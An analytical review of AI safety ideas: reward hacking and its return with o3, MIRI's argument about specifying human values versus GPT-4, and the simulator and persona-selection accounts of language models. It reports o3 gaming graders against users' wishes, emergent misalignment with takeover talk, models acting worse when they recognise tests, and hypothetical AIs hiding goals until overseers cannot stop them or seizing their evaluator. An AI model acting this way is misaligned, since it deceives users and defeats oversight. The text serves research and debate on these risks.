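Amodei and colleagues predicted that reward hacking would become more common, and their forecast has held up so far. At the time, the known examples were mostly video games, simulations and evolved circuits. In 2025, METR had the impression, which it had not measured, that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models. But Amodei and colleagues gave no rate, date or type of system, so their forecast could hardly have failed. They also attributed the increase to complexity. Language models have become more complex, but developers have also trained them much more by reinforcement learning, and these studies do not separate the two effects. Reward hacking rose during a single training run of o3, which suggests that the amount of reinforcement learning matters in itself.

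The remedies suggested in OpenAI's post about the boat have fared worse. OpenAI thought an agent might learn to finish the race from human demonstrations, from a little human feedback, or from experience of many similar games that would give it some common sense. Language models have had something like all of these, and o3 still cheated when it could identify what its users wanted. OpenAI did warn that the remedies might have shortcomings, and METR suspects that the cheating comes from training on tasks scored by a program, a different stage from training on human feedback. Still, the remedies were based on the idea that an agent misbehaves because nobody has managed to tell it what they want.

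That idea was never part of the formula, which contains a reward and a policy. An agent's understanding of its designer affects the policy only if the reward depends on that understanding. Someone in 2016 who trusted the formula more than the common-sense remedies would have been less surprised by o3.

But the formula does not address another of METR's observations. METR's tests gave the models a score but no reward, and the score had no effect on their training. METR infers that the models had learned to cheat in training and carried this over to similar tasks, which matches Turner's view that reward builds habits. The models given the rewritten grid puzzles also behaved badly before any training on those puzzles. Højmark and colleagues' later version of o3 fits the older view better, since it acted on its beliefs about the grader. Language models seem to do both, and neither side of the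 2022 argument had a theory of when each would happen.

The old theory therefore predicted the central result, that training by reward leads capable agents to exploit faulty rewards. It fits the other results less closely. Agents in 2016 hacked their rewards because they were competent and had learned nothing beyond their task, whereas agents in 2025 can form a judgment about whether such hacking is cheating.

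### One framework, several verdicts

| Part of the framework | Old systems | Scope | Return of reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exploit badly specified rewards | Holds | Claimed for other kinds of AI, and held there | Holds |
| Trained agents have reward as their goal | Doubtful for habit learners, better for planners | Too wide when applied to every RL agent | Partly holds, for a new reason |
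| Impact penalties can limit side effects | Unfinished | Only a proposal | These studies did not test it |

The first part passes every test. A boat with the same reward would still do best by circling, and the claim also held for systems that nobody was building in 2016. Researchers paid it less attention for several years because they were studying models trained with little or no reward, so its decline was turnover caused by changing systems. The comparison is imperfect because reward training returned in networks that had first been trained on much of the internet, and this earlier training could have explained an absence of reward hacking. The result is stronger because reward hacking reappeared despite this difference.

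The second part was an error when people applied it to RL agents in general, though it was reasonable for planning agents. Turner's challenge to the general claim required only the training methods of the 1990s, and anyone who understood the update rule could have raised the same doubt about the Atari programs. The case for error is less secure than the one against sparse autoencoders as a complete dictionary, because it rests mainly on an argument. Nobody seems to have run a test like Højmark and colleagues' on the game-playing agents.

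Changes in AI systems have reduced only part of the problem that impact penalties were meant to address. Ignorance, as when a robot breaks a vase because it doesn't know vases matter, is now a smaller part of the problem. But an LLM agent with access to a company's files can still do a great deal of damage while completing a task, and o3's disregard of its instructions suggests that knowing the damage matters may not prevent it. It is as unclear now as it was in 2016 whether penalizing an agent for changing its environment would help.

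Researchers using the framework also expected reinforcement learning to be central to advanced AI. Amodei and colleagues were careful to say that reinforcement learning showed growing promise but that agents of the kind they discussed were not the only possible kind of AI. Less careful writers treated the reward-maximising agent as the form that any powerful AI would take, and for some years the leading language models were counterexamples. Those writers were mistaken about the framework's scope, even though the later return of reinforcement learning has made their view look more foresighted than it was.

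Turner has become less confident partly because language models are trained on many descriptions of intelligent machines that will do anything for reward, and may learn to apply those descriptions to themselves and behave accordingly. This possibility further complicates the second verdict. If so, the old claim was wrong about the agents it was written for but is becoming truer of later ones, partly because people wrote it down.

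## The dispute over GPT-4 and the specification of human values

The score in CoastRunners left out most of what its designers cared about, and they could have fixed that by changing the score. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, had long argued that this kind of fix would fail for a powerful enough system. They said that human values are too complex to write down and that the system would exploit whatever the designers left out. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that answered most everyday moral questions sensibly, although nobody had programmed it with a definition of good and bad. Some people took this as evidence against MIRI's argument, but MIRI's researchers answered that the argument had been about something else. The two sides therefore disagree about whether any turnover has happened and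 about its cause.

### The burning building and the cauldron

In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device with no intelligence that makes chosen outcomes more likely. It contains a small time machine that resets time with a probability that depends on what has just happened. If it resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails, the odds of seeing tails become 99 to 1.

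A man in a wheelchair uses the pump to get his elderly mother out of a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he selects her from a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. He wanted her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and he would have accepted some losses, such as the death of the family dog, but not others. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

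One reader later objected that rescues from burning buildings are much more common than explosions that throw people out, so the pump would usually produce a rescue. Whether that is right depends on how strongly the pump selects against rescues. Suppose a rescue starts out 10,000 times as likely as an explosion, and the pump never resets after an explosion. If it resets after 99% of rescues, a rescue is still 100 times as likely. If it resets after all but one rescue in a million, the explosion is 100 times as likely. So a badly worded wish that is fairly safe with a weak optimiser (a system that searches for outcomes with a high score) becomes deadly when the optimiser is strong.

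MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk that Yudkowsky gave at Stanford University in 2016, applies the argument to AI. The AI in the talk has a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score, and chooses the actions with the highest expected score. A robot that has to fill a cauldron might have this one:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

People also care whether the workshop floods or anyone gets hurt, but the function gives these outcomes no weight. This omission matters only when the robot is capable enough to do more than fill the cauldron or leave it empty. The function also gives the robot no reason to stop, because another bucket always slightly raises the probability that the cauldron is full. The example comes from the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom floods the house. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* places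 that story among many old tales about the gap between what people wish for and what they mean.

Yudkowsky also described an AI that maximises smiles. At first it makes people happy. A smarter version thinks of injecting them with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. A still smarter version plans to alter people's brains to produce their own opiates. By now it understands the programmers well enough to know they would object, so it behaves well until they can no longer stop it. In the meantime, Yudkowsky said, the programmers may be excited by how many new moral problems it gets right.

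### Barnett's argument

In October 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett published a critique of MIRI's position. He granted that MIRI had never said AI would fail to understand human values, and he asked readers not to attribute that claim to him. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Aligning an AI involves at least two problems. One is to obtain a function that scores outcomes about as an ordinary person would, and the other is to make the AI pursue what the function scores highly.
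2. MIRI's researchers thought both problems were hard.
3. Their main reason for thinking the first was hard was that human values are complex.
4. Solving the first problem takes more than an AI that understands values, because such an AI might lie about them or stay silent. People must be able to consult the function and use its answers.
5. GPT-4 tells people which outcomes are good and bad almost as reliably as an ordinary person, and it usually does what users mean instead of what they literally say.
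6. GPT-4 therefore comes close to solving the first problem, and its successors will probably come closer.
7. The first problem is therefore easier than MIRI thought, and MIRI's researchers should be somewhat more optimistic about alignment as a whole.

Barnett's conclusion is modest, since he did not claim to have solved the second problem and called it the hard part. The historical dispute is mostly about the second premise, and he had decent evidence for it. Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares called the flooding broom a fairly realistic portrayal of AI. He also said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in correctly connecting the AI's search for high scores to the result. These two tasks are close to Barnett's two problems.

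The sixth premise depends on how good the function has to be. MIRI could argue that human-level moral judgement was never enough. Barnett replied that the 2007 essay describes the target as the judgements "you" would make, which fit inside one person's brain. He suspected that MIRI had expected fluent language to arrive only just before human-level AI, too late to help with alignment. Yudkowsky acknowledged in his reply that MIRI had not expected GPT-4.

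### Caring, and surviving optimisation

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He said the complexity of values mattered because something complex had to get into the AI's preferences, which was much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim that Barnett had explicitly disowned. Barnett's objection seems fair, although the comparison also implies that prediction was never the main obstacle.

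Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, explained why preferences should be harder to instil than knowledge. Training tends to correct an AI's false beliefs about economics or human psychology because they make it fail at tasks, but an AI with the wrong goals may do just as well at those tasks. If it has acquired half of human values, nothing pushes it to acquire the other half. A critic objected that developers choose what training rewards, so they can penalise bad behaviour as heavily as false beliefs. Bensinger answered that an AI with some other goal may behave well only because it has worked out that its programmers want it to, in which case training cannot distinguish it from an AI with the right goal.

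The participants also disagreed about what a scoring function would be good for. One pointed out that an instruction to ask GPT what is good is very short, even though the values it refers to are complex. Bensinger replied that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is also short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. The counterargument was that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and check each step.

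Yudkowsky added a note to his essay in May 2024, and in the exchange that followed he argued that any such function has to exist as some physical thing. If it is a person pressing a button, a capable AI may find that drugging the person or seizing the button gets a higher score. Barnett expected supervisors to stay in control, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one and simpler AI tools can help. This exchange is much closer to a real disagreement than the argument over who said what, since it concerns what happens when a strong system searches for flaws in its evaluator.

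Soares made the same point about the values themselves. He thought the hard part was singling out concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does would not achieve this. In his view, ordinary people can't do it directly either, but careful people might do it indirectly, by pointing an AI at whatever humanity would want after more thought. He thought pointing it at a language model's picture of humanity would probably be worse, because small flaws in the picture would compound. When Barnett asked for something that people can do and models will not, Soares predicted that a model trained only on text from before 1991 would not invent such indirect schemes. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially.

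Another participant put the problem in terms of simplicity. Suppose training tends to produce simple goals, and each extra bit of information needed to pick out a goal halves its chances:

P(goal) ∝ 2^(−K)

K is the number of bits needed to pick out the goal, given what the AI already knows about the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human values take 40 bits and "whatever the raters approve of" takes 30. The rival goal is then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. For a model that knows more about the world, the figures might be 25 and 15. Human values are now much easier to specify, but the rival goal is still 1,024 times as likely. Nobody can measure K for a real network, but the calculation shows that GPT-4's grasp of values helps with the second problem only if it reduces the difference in bits between the goal people want and its rivals.

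### Two meanings of "human values"

After reading the whole discussion, one participant concluded that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett and most of the commenters meant what people say when asked what they value and what they would do in various situations, which GPT-4 could supply. MIRI's researchers meant what people would value if they knew more and had reflected for much longer, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. Working that out would take new moral ideas, so GPT-4 could not supply it. The participant was not sure that this second meaning was coherent.

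The diagnosis explains a good deal, including Soares's remark that ordinary people can't do the job directly, but it doesn't cover one of Barnett's answers. Yudkowsky had advised against building an AI with complete human values at the first attempt. He preferred to start with one limited to a particular task, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. The ordinary meaning of "values" is mostly sufficient for this limited version. Yudkowsky still thought it would only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Barnett counted GPT-4 as substantial progress on the limited version. Bensinger replied to similar points that the cauldron example was meant to show that even a small task is hard to turn into a goal that stays harmless when an AI maximises it, and had never been about a robot that misunderstands the word "fill".

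### Three readings

| Reading | Kind of turnover | Main support | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The argument was wrong | Error | MIRI called even limited specifications very hard, and GPT-4 handles many of them | MIRI had itself proposed that AI learn values from data |
| It was right about systems that did not learn from human text | Changed systems | Game-playing agents exploited hand-written scores, while language models usually infer what people mean | The older texts seldom limit the claim to such systems |
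| It was about superhuman systems and is untested | None so far | The older texts concern very powerful optimisers | It is hard to say what evidence could count against it in advance |

Researchers could help separate these readings by training two agents to the same level of skill on household tasks, one with a hand-written reward and no human text, and the other with a language model scoring its behaviour. If a moderate effort produced a hand-written reward that worked, MIRI's argument would have been wrong even about the older kind of system. If only the language model's scores worked, that would support the reading that AI systems changed.

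Testing the third reading requires strong optimisation. Researchers could have a system search harder and harder for outcomes that a language model scores highly, and ask careful people to judge the highest-scoring ones. If people kept agreeing with the model as the search intensified, the third reading would lose support. There is already some evidence that models trained as graders do badly on answers from newer models, but a difference in style could explain it. The experiment also can't test the plans that worry MIRI, because people don't understand those plans well enough to judge them reliably.

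METR's tests of o3 provide some evidence for MIRI's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it, since o3 cheated even though it could recognise that its plan was contrary to what the user wanted. The tests also slightly weaken Barnett's fifth premise, because o3 did not do what its users meant. But they don't undermine his main point, since o3 assessed its own cheating correctly and anyone could have asked it for that assessment.

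### Changes of mind by 2026

Some researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

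Part of their reasoning fits the second reading. Garriga-Alonso says that training on human data produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". Seb Krier of Google DeepMind contrasts this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, and notes that nobody knew how to teach human values to a system like that. However, MIRI's researchers say they always expected advanced AI to understand values, so this reasoning affects MIRI's argument only if understanding values makes the other steps easier.

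Their other reasons have little to do with specification. Garriga-Alonso also argues that models improve gradually, so developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Dalrymple finds current models better aligned than he expected and is hopeful about using AI to oversee AI. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the fall in his estimate comes from the discovery that models pick up values from text. These are also only two people, and their changes of mind may not represent the field.

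Other researchers quoted by Transformer think the main test is still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says the field is working "on easy mode" because its models "aren't really superhuman yet". His colleague Evan Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, says that oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but that a lot will break down once models are far beyond human ability. All three accept the recent good news but hold something like the third reading.

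Yudkowsky and Soares restated their view in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines its central argument in an essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic. According to Carlsmith, they argue that present methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour in training but will lead to catastrophe in more powerful systems. The problem here comes from the drives that training produces, and has little to do with a badly written specification. The older idea remains as an assumption that an AI's goals must be exactly right, because extreme optimisation of slightly wrong goals would leave almost nothing of value.

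Carlsmith accepts that assumption for an AI that pursues long-term outcomes as hard as it can, but he denies that anyone needs to build one. An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can have odd motives and still be safe, much as an image classifier can be reliable without seeing pictures the way people do. He also takes some comfort from training on human text, because it gives an AI concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, when they can still shape its motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not have aimed human desires at passing on genes, because early humans had no concept of that.

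Carlsmith thinks pessimists often count bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is hard but don't count good behaviour there as evidence that it is easy. That criticism seems right, and it applies to the third reading whenever people use that reading to dismiss every encouraging result. But Carlsmith shares much of the authors' alarm. He expects AI motives to remain somewhat alien, and he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to turn down chances to take power.

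### What the argument claimed to cover

The old-system test can't be applied directly, because nobody has built the system that MIRI had in mind, a very powerful optimiser with a hand-written utility function. The nearest real examples are game-playing agents, and the boat in CoastRunners behaved as the argument predicts. The return test would need a highly capable system that had learned nothing from human text. The recent return of reinforcement learning doesn't provide one, because it involved language models, which learn from human text.

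The dispute therefore depends mostly on whether the earlier claims covered systems like GPT-4, judged by what MIRI's researchers wrote before its release. Yudkowsky's note of May 2024, which explains that his essay concerned what an AI would have to want and that its central example was not an AI, comes too late to count. But the essay begins by separating genies for which no wish is safe from genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", and GPT-4 probably belongs with the latter. Yudkowsky (2016) asked about an "arbitrarily smart and powerful agent" in the abstract of his Stanford talk, *The AI Alignment Problem*, and said in the talk that all the difficulties he predicted "turn upon notions of AI capability". The smile-maximiser was already described as solving moral problems and knowing what its programmers wanted, so the distinction between knowing and caring predates 2023.

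Other passages support Barnett. In the same talk, Yudkowsky introduced the cauldron example with an agent that "might be only slightly advanced". In his remark about limited tasks, he did not say that the difficulty would begin only above human level. Even well-informed readers were unsure what he meant. Richard Ngo opened his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky on alignment by asking which types of AI Yudkowsky had in mind. Popular versions went further. The summary of Rational Animations' *The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), a video released six months after GPT-4, describes humanity as having no idea how to make AIs follow complex goals that track human values.

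The argument's claims therefore deserve different verdicts. Hand-written approximations do fail under strong optimisation, as far as anyone can tell, but people worry about them less because developers now train models on human text, so this is turnover from changed systems. One could call it an error too, for overlooking what a system can learn from text, but the same objection about deeper laws would have made the Phillips curve a plain mistake. MIRI also seems to have overestimated how hard it would be to get usable judgements about ordinary tasks, which is an error, though a smaller one than critics often allege. The people who claimed that a specification must survive superhuman optimisation have not dropped that claim, and no system yet built can test it.

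## Language models as simulators of characters

Unlike the reward-maximising agent and MIRI's powerful optimiser, a base model only continues text and does not obviously have goals of its own. By 2022, some people who had spent many hours with OpenAI's GPT-3 thought that AI safety had no good description of such a system. One of them, who writes under the name Janus, proposed in an essay calling it a simulator. *janus simulators*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, dates the essay to September 2022, just before ChatGPT was released. Language models have changed a lot since then, and researchers have revised the framework to keep up. The proponents of one recent version have also stated a condition under which they expect it to fail.

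### A predictor and the characters it writes

Given some text, a base model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model so that the words people actually wrote get high probabilities, which means lowering this loss:

Loss = −[log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + log P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + …]

To produce new text, a program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this can produce a story in which a villain plans a murder and a detective tries to stop him.

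On the simulators view, a villain and a detective in a story can each have a goal, but the model that writes them has neither goal. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that obey those laws. We don't blame the laws of physics when a student fails an exam. Similarly, a wrong answer from GPT-3 may only mean that the prompt led it to write a character who doesn't know the right one. A model that gets better at predicting text won't necessarily write cleverer characters, because it also has to predict foolish people accurately.

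On this view, training a model to predict text should not give it goals. An RL agent acts during training, and the consequences of its actions determine its reward. A base model in training only predicts text that already exists, so its predictions do not affect what it sees next. This training therefore does not favour a model that tries to make future text easier to predict, or that resists being switched off.

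One can write the idea as an average over possible characters:

P(next word | text) = Σ_c P(c | text) × P(next word | text, c)

Here c is a character who might be writing, and P(c | text) is the probability that c is the writer, given the text so far. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) describes the simulators view in roughly this way and adds that some characters are more likely than others to begin with.

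One critic argued that the view was wrong from the start. Some web pages show a password's hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, followed by the password itself. To predict the password, a model would have to reverse the hash. Imitating the writer would not help, because the writer had the password first. The critic concluded that much of what GPT does is ordinary problem-solving. Defenders answered that Janus had never claimed that the model re-enacts whatever produced the text, only that text develops under repeated prediction much as a simulated world develops under its rules. This answer works, but it leaves a weaker claim, and we learn less from it about what happens inside the model.

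Chat products then made one character much more important than the others. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues described language models in terms of role play. *The Artificial Self* mentions that models readily generate claims to have made a hidden choice when no such choice exists. This fits the role-play description, as an actor playing someone who has thought of a number doesn't need to think of one. In the 2025 essay "the void", nostalgebraist pointed out how little developers had specified about the character they wanted. A language model has to get the rest from its training text.

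### Selecting the Assistant

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic named this line of thought the persona selection model and made it more definite, without claiming that the ideas were new. They claim that a language model learns in its first stage of training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional machines, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. In the formula, this means that post-training makes one c far more probable than the rest and fills in its details. People who use an AI assistant mainly interact with this character, so one can predict the product's behaviour from the character's traits.

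The model also includes a rule for predicting the effects of training. If developers train on a response y to a request x, the Assistant will become more like the sort of character who would say y in reply to x.

The main evidence is an effect called emergent misalignment, which Betley and others reported in 2025. They trained a language model to answer simple programming requests with code that contained security holes. The model then expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to programming. In a related experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s.

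The rule explains both results by what the training examples imply about the person who wrote them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant could be one of three kinds of programmer, and that an honest and competent one puts a security hole in 1% of answers, a careless one in 30% and a malicious one in 90%. Bayes' theorem then gives these probabilities:

| Kind of programmer | Before training | After one flawed answer | After five flawed answers |
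|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and competent | 90% | 23% | about 0% |
| Careless | 9.9% | 75% | 29% |
| Malicious | 0.1% | 2% | 71% |

Now suppose the user asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. All three programmers would supply it, so the answers give no evidence of which one is writing, and the probabilities don't change. Similarly, when researchers trained a real model on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it explicitly, the model did not become broadly misaligned. They call this inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues compare it to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

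The calculation can't literally describe training. The real training sets had far more than five flawed answers, and by this calculation that many would make the malicious programmer almost certain. Yet one of the model's proponents has said that openly malicious replies remain quite rare after this training. Marks and colleagues also think equating training with updating on evidence is somewhat too strong. A similar change of prompts worked only partly in Anthropic's experiments on reward hacking.

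Other evidence comes from behaviour that nobody trained directly. Berglund and others trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to act as Pangolin, the model responded in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. When researchers started a response from Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training would have taught that goal. Lu and others found a direction in the activations of post-trained models that tracks how far a model is acting as the Assistant, and the same direction already existed in the base models. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotional content was as easy to detect in the activations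 of base models as in their post-trained versions.

One reader objected that the simulator account could have explained the opposite result equally well. If insecure code had caused no wider misbehaviour, its proponents could have said that most people who write insecure code are decent but badly taught. In the table, the careless programmer is the most probable after one flawed answer. The authors' side replied that the code looked worse than careless. About one in six training examples gave every user of the computer full access to a file, although nobody had asked for that. In any case, the relevant measure is the increase over the original model, and in the table a single answer makes the malicious programmer about 23 times more probable.

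The reply seems right about the direction of the effect, but the reader asked for surprising predictions made in advance. The persona selection model does not give the size of the effect, and the experiments came before the 2026 statement of the theory.

### A test of base models in October 2026

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) tested whether a base model can recognise traces of a character in a post-trained model's writing, even when other readers can't. It should be able to if post-training draws on characters the base model already knows.

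Amram gave a post-trained model a hidden instruction that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity to, and so should act helpful, harmless and honest. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Filters removed any answer that looked harmful or unusual. For each remaining answer, Amram computed

Λ = log P(answer | description of a secretly harmful assistant) − log P(answer | neutral description)

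with both probabilities taken from the base model. A positive Λ means that the base model finds the answer more likely from the harmful character. Since one answer carries little information, Amram added up Λ over 30 answers. He compared the result with two post-trained models, which read the same answers and had to say which instruction lay behind them. One of these was the model that had written the answers, and the other was GPT-4.1. The scores below use the same scale as the harmful-prompt detectors discussed earlier, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

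| What the scorer had to tell apart | Base model | Better of the two post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists from owl lovers and train lovers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Number lists from owl lovers and eagle lovers | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Advice with a secret wish to harm, and with no instruction | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Advice with a secret wish to harm, and to befriend | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Number lists with a secret wish to harm, and to befriend | 0.52 | 0.45 |

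The base model did far better on the hidden wish to harm, except in lists of numbers, where nothing worked. A base model from a different company's family also detected much of the signal, which suggests that the signal comes from what the models learned about human text and not from a quirk of one network. Part of the signal may be stylistic, however. When Amram also told the models not to mention their favourite bird, the base model could no longer separate owl lovers from eagle lovers in ordinary prose, though it still could in the number lists.

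Amram's experiment is good support for the claim that base models already contain the ingredients of a post-trained model's characters. It is less informative about the newest assistants, because Amram used small open models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 families (Qwen2.5 dates from 2024) and created the characters with an instruction instead of long post-training. The experiment therefore doesn't test how very heavy reinforcement learning affects the Assistant.

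### Preferences outside the Assistant's lines

Marks and colleagues also discuss evidence that seems to count against their view. Assistants sometimes make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They suggest that the model is trying to write a competent character and failing, like a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water and has a scientist say it is 50°C. This is plausible for arithmetic, but the explanation is very flexible, because almost any inhuman behaviour could be described as a failed attempt at human behaviour.

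A coin-flip experiment is harder to explain away. In the prompt, a user says a coin flip will decide whether the Assistant works out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice (heads) or writes a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The prompt ends just before the user reports the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's words with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although the Assistant's preference between the tasks would not affect how a fair coin lands.

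The researchers repeated this with 50 combinations of tasks and sides of the coin, so a habit of writing "heads" can't explain the result. The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about half the probability.

Marks and colleagues describe several explanations for this, which differ in where they locate the preference. In what they call the operating system view, the network only runs characters, and the Assistant's traits have carried over into the network's other writing. The network may instead have learned to tell stories in which events go the way the Assistant would like. In the most worrying view, the network has preferences of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. People in the field call such a hidden agent a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction.

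In intermediate cases, a simple mechanism chooses between characters. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The switch would mislead the user even though neither character lied, and someone who examined both characters for dishonesty would find none.

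Marks and colleagues count the coin flips as evidence against treating a post-trained model as a pure predictor, though they don't think the flips settle which explanation is right. The strict simulators view, which attributes goals to the characters but not to the model, therefore fits the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 better than the post-trained version.

### When the authors expect it to fail

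Marks and colleagues expect the Assistant character to account for most of an AI assistant's behaviour for two reasons. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that the base model already has. Second, the base model can already play many kinds of characters, so adapting one is an easy way to do well in training, much as evolution adapts an existing limb instead of growing a new one.

They expect the first reason to weaken. It is already uncertain, because one study found that language models struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their original training text, while another found that small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Programs that started from random weights have also learned chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so training can create goal-directed behaviour without simulating a character. If developers massively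 scale up post-training, there will be more chance for such behaviour to develop in language models. The second reason could also fail if developers train models for work that resembles nothing in human writing, such as interpreting industrial sensors or directly running equipment in hundreds of factories.

Heavy enough post-training may produce agency that belongs to no character, which would make the framework less useful. Marks and colleagues note that post-training grew substantially in 2025, but that they had not "intuitively found" the framework to be a weaker predictor over that year. They think it could stay as useful as it has been or become substantially less so.

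That is an impression, not a measurement, from people at a company that builds these systems. One of the few measurements of a model during heavy reinforcement learning is Højmark and colleagues' study of o3, in which the grader's supposed wishes came to matter much more as training went on. This could mean that training had selected a character who is eager to please graders, or equally that it had built a drive towards reward that works through whatever character is speaking.

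A reader of the post raised the further possibility that reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant until it resembles nobody in the training text. One author compared this to the forelimbs of mammals, which developed from the same structure but look very different. The agency would then still belong to a character, so the stated condition would not strictly apply. But knowledge of people and fiction would no longer help predict what the character does, and the framework would have lost most of its use. The same author admitted that power-seeking could come from a character or from outside one, and that the two are hard to tell apart.

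### Wrong from the start, or outgrown

The hash critic is unusual in calling the original idea a mistake about base models. Most later critics accept much of it and disagree about how far it applies to present or future systems.

One dispute is whether the Assistant is a character like any other. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote the persona selection model, has pointed to an apparent symmetry between the Assistant and, say, a simulated John F. Kennedy. A critic replied that the symmetry breaks once a model interacts with the world. A simulated Kennedy can't telephone his wife or sign a cheque, and he will be puzzled to find himself solving programming problems. A model that takes itself to be an AI assistant meets the users, files and programming tools it would expect. The critic argues that experience therefore pushes a model towards an accurate picture of itself, which he calls a self-model.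 He predicts that it would be hard to train a model on many programming tasks and keep it believing that it was president in the 1960s.

Nobody seems to have tried that experiment, but some evidence points the same way. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* cites findings that some post-trained models can recognise their own writing while base models can't. It also reports that when a model plays a pirate or a dragon, the best predictor of which texts it recognises is how surprising they are to that character relative to the Assistant. The Assistant seems to remain a reference point even when the model plays someone else. The critic still finds the simulator and role-play views useful and says the asymmetry arises in models that act and see the results, so his complaint is mainly that models have changed and the framework no longer fits them. But he also thinks some self-knowledge could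 form before post-training, so changes in the models don't explain his whole complaint.

*The Artificial Self* develops a related view and is harder to classify. Its general objection would apply to any system that can reflect. People infer who they are partly from their own past behaviour, and it would be odd to call this narrowing down a fixed list of personalities. If that is right, the idea of selection was incomplete all along. But the paper also describes present AI identities as incoherent and easy to change. In its experiments, telling a model to identify with its weights, with a single conversation or with a whole family of models could alter its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. The paper predicts that these identities will settle as developers train later systems on more material written by or about AI.

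Even some researchers who build on the persona selection model now use a looser idea of selection. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers and warns that it may have values nobody intended.

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* argues most directly that the systems changed. A simulator does not act on the world it describes and has no stable character of its own. But an LLM agent's words set off real actions, and post-training has made some outputs very unlikely in any context. Models are therefore gradually becoming agents that predict their own behaviour. The essay defines an action as a belief that becomes true because the system holds it. For example, a person's prediction that they will pick up a glass counts as an action if it reliably leads them to pick it up.

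The essay's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still behaved unethically about a quarter of the time when it had recognised a situation as a test. The essay suggests that the model was writing the most coherent continuation of an obviously staged scene. That explanation is close to the original simulators view, so the example is weaker evidence of change. The essay says that the transition is incomplete and that models can still behave in many inconsistent ways in different contexts.

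*I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* looks further ahead, to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems far more capable than people. It accepts the persona selection model as "roughly true, for now", though incomplete. It argues that no base model has read anything written by a real superintelligence, so if reinforcement learning makes the Assistant superhuman, the model will have to extrapolate how such a character behaves. People develop their values through experience and reflection, whereas the Assistant would develop under pressure to solve programming and mathematics problems. The essay concludes that the Assistant's values would differ from those people would reach by growing wiser.

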